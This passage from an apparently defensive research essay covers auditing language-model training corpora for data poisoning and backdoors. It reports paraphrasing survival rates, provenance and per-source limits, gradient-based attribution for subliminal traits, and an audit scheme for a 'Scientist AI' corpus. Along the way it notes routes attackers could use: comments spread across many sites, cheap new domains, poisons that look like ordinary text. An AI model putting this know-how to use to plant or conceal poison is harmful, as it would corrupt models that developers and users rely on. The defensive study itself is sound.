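Developers could also paraphrase the corpus, as some already do to improve the quality of web text. In the comment study, a language model rephrased between 257 and 310 documents for each of four kinds of poison. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, a trigger for harmful compliance in 6.7%, and a false claim that one company or product was better than another in 65.3%. At those rates, if 10,000 documents of each kind were planted, the poison would survive in roughly 120, 670 and 6,530 of them respectively, so only the random characters would come close to the limit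 of 100. Paraphrasing works best against poison that looks strange, so it may not remove false statements about safety that read like ordinary text.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* points out that standard audits of the text would also miss poisons that show no visible sign in any single document. Training a small model on a suspicious batch is not a reliable test either, because poison that has little effect alone can plant a backdoor when combined with matching clean data, as *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) warns.

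An auditor can avoid having to recognize poison by checking a document's provenance, meaning who could have written or changed it and how it entered the corpus. The comment study proposes treating visitors' comments separately from the main text of a page, or removing them. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare copies of a page from different dates to find text that visitors have added. Website operators could require accounts and limit how fast people can post. WordPress, a program for running websites, was present on 85.2% of the pages with comments, so a change to its defaults would reach most of them.

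Limiting how many documents each source may contribute uses provenance to set a minimum number of sources an attacker must control. With a limit of ten, planting 100 documents takes ten sources and planting 250 takes 25. The limit has to apply to whoever controls the text, because someone who leaves one comment on each of 250 websites stays within any limit per website. The sources also have to be hard to fake, for example because each needs a long publishing record under the same owner. If an attacker can use new domains bought for a few dollars each, needing 25 sources is little obstacle.

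The most drastic option is to train on a small corpus from trusted sources. If 250 of a million documents are poisoned, an auditor who reads about 12,000 at random has a 95% chance of reading at least one of them, and a team of ten could read the entire corpus in a year. If the near-constant count extends to corpora of this size, about 250 documents would still be enough for an attacker who managed to insert them. A small corpus helps because attackers have fewer ways to add documents and auditors can check every one, but a model trained on it would contain much less information about the world.

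### Tracing a behaviour back to the data

A developer can also start from something a model does and search for the training documents responsible, which researchers call training data attribution. Many methods use gradients, which describe how a document would change the model's parameters, to find documents that push the model towards the behaviour. Attribution normally requires a behaviour to start from, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger doesn't have one.

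GradDiff, a method published on 26 November 2026, is meant to find a planted trait when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested it on a kind of poison that gets past ordinary filters. One model is instructed to like something, such as Ronald Reagan, and then answers everyday questions. A second model trained on the answers picks up the preference, even after a filter has removed the explicit references.

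The experiments used four such preferences (the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Reagan and Stalin), 4,000 poisoned answers and a clean version of each answer. According to Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a summary written by a language model, GradDiff pointed to British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history, respectively. An auditor who saw those themes would have a fair idea of what somebody had planted.

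Removing the poison took other methods, which require knowing the trait. The researchers replaced 1% of the poisoned answers with their clean versions and measured how often the trained model mentioned the subject the poison promoted.

| How the replaced answers were chosen | Rate of mentions |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| By a language model acting as judge | 54% |
| By MAGIC, an attribution method | 37% |
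| By SwapMagic, a new method in the same work | 31% |

Changing one answer in a hundred halved the effect, which is impressive and shows that the influence of such poison can be very unevenly distributed. But the test was much easier than a real audit, and nothing like a search for one poisoned document in a million. Every poisoned answer had a clean version to replace it, and the researchers could estimate unusually well how a change to the data would affect training. According to Barlark, they call the task unrealistically favourable and got negative preliminary results in more realistic settings. The methods were also slow and expensive.

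Other work on attribution gives little reason to expect that scale soon. Nautival (2026), in *Traceprop*, recorded the information attribution needs during training, which lengthened the fine-tuning of a 1-billion-parameter model by only 2.6%. Computing time is not the only obstacle, though, because in a test with planted backdoors, gradient attribution found the poison no better than simple measures such as the size of each example's gradient. *Concept Influence* describes approximations that run more than 20 times faster than gradient methods, but they are competitive only when the training data closely resemble the situations in which the behaviour appears.

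Riedl (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, used attribution to find which parts of a pretraining corpus support social and scientific reasoning. Scores for single documents were too noisy, so Riedl added them up over 576 combinations of topic and format. If the 260 million documents in the example were split evenly among that many groups, each would hold about 450,000. An auditor who knew the right group would still have to find a few hundred documents within it.

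Removing documents that plainly show a behaviour may not remove the behaviour. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, filtered fine-tuning data for traits such as bold formatting or telling users that their feelings are valid, and often saw very little change. *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* reports similar trouble with safety behaviours and leaves open which examples cause them. A rare-trigger backdoor should be easier to remove from the data, because a text search will find the documents once somebody knows the trigger. Attribution would be most useful for poisons that have no phrase to search for, but outside the laboratory it has had the least success with those.

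### An audit for a scientist-style corpus

Contextualization changes what an audit should look for. A chatbot developer wants malicious pages out of the corpus, but the designers of Scientist AI have reason to keep many of them as records of what somebody said. For them, the dangerous errors are recording a false claim as a fact and recording one author as many.

The limit for factual observations has to be zero, because a single false one gets a posterior probability of 1. Sampling can't establish that there are none, so somebody has to check every record, or at least every instrument and database that supplies them. This part of the corpus suits the small, trusted approach. Hashes also help, since they show that nobody has altered a measurement between its source and the training run.

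For communication acts, the most suitable defences are provenance and limits per controller. The rewriting program has to record the source, venue and date of each statement anyway, and an ideal Predictor weighs a claim by its number of independent sources. If the program records a visitor's comment on a university's website as a statement by the university, an attacker can gain the university's credibility just by posting a comment. Duplicates can stay in the corpus as long as the records link them to a common origin. Paraphrasing is a poor defence here because a record of what somebody said has to preserve the words. Filtering out suspicious claims is also a poor defence because it would delete evidence.

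Auditors can't verify provenance by sampling alone. If they check the source details of 3,000 random records and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all records are wrong. But 0.1% of 260 million records is 260,000, far above any limit the experiments support. Ruling out 100 wrong records by sampling would take the same 7.7 million checks as before.

An audit could more usefully certify how hard it was to get text into the corpus. With a limit of ten documents per controller, the audit might state that an outsider would have needed at least ten approved sources to plant 100 documents. Auditors could check this statement by examining the approval rules, the ownership of the sources and the record of who had access to the data, without recognizing any poisoned pages. The statement would not cover an employee who tampered with the corpus, and it would be wrong if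 somebody secretly controlled several sources or had broken into them.

Such a certificate could hold for a corpus of any size, since it depends on how the curators admit text. To know whether ten sources is a high enough barrier, researchers would have to test a Predictor and measure how many documents it takes to lower its estimate of harm.
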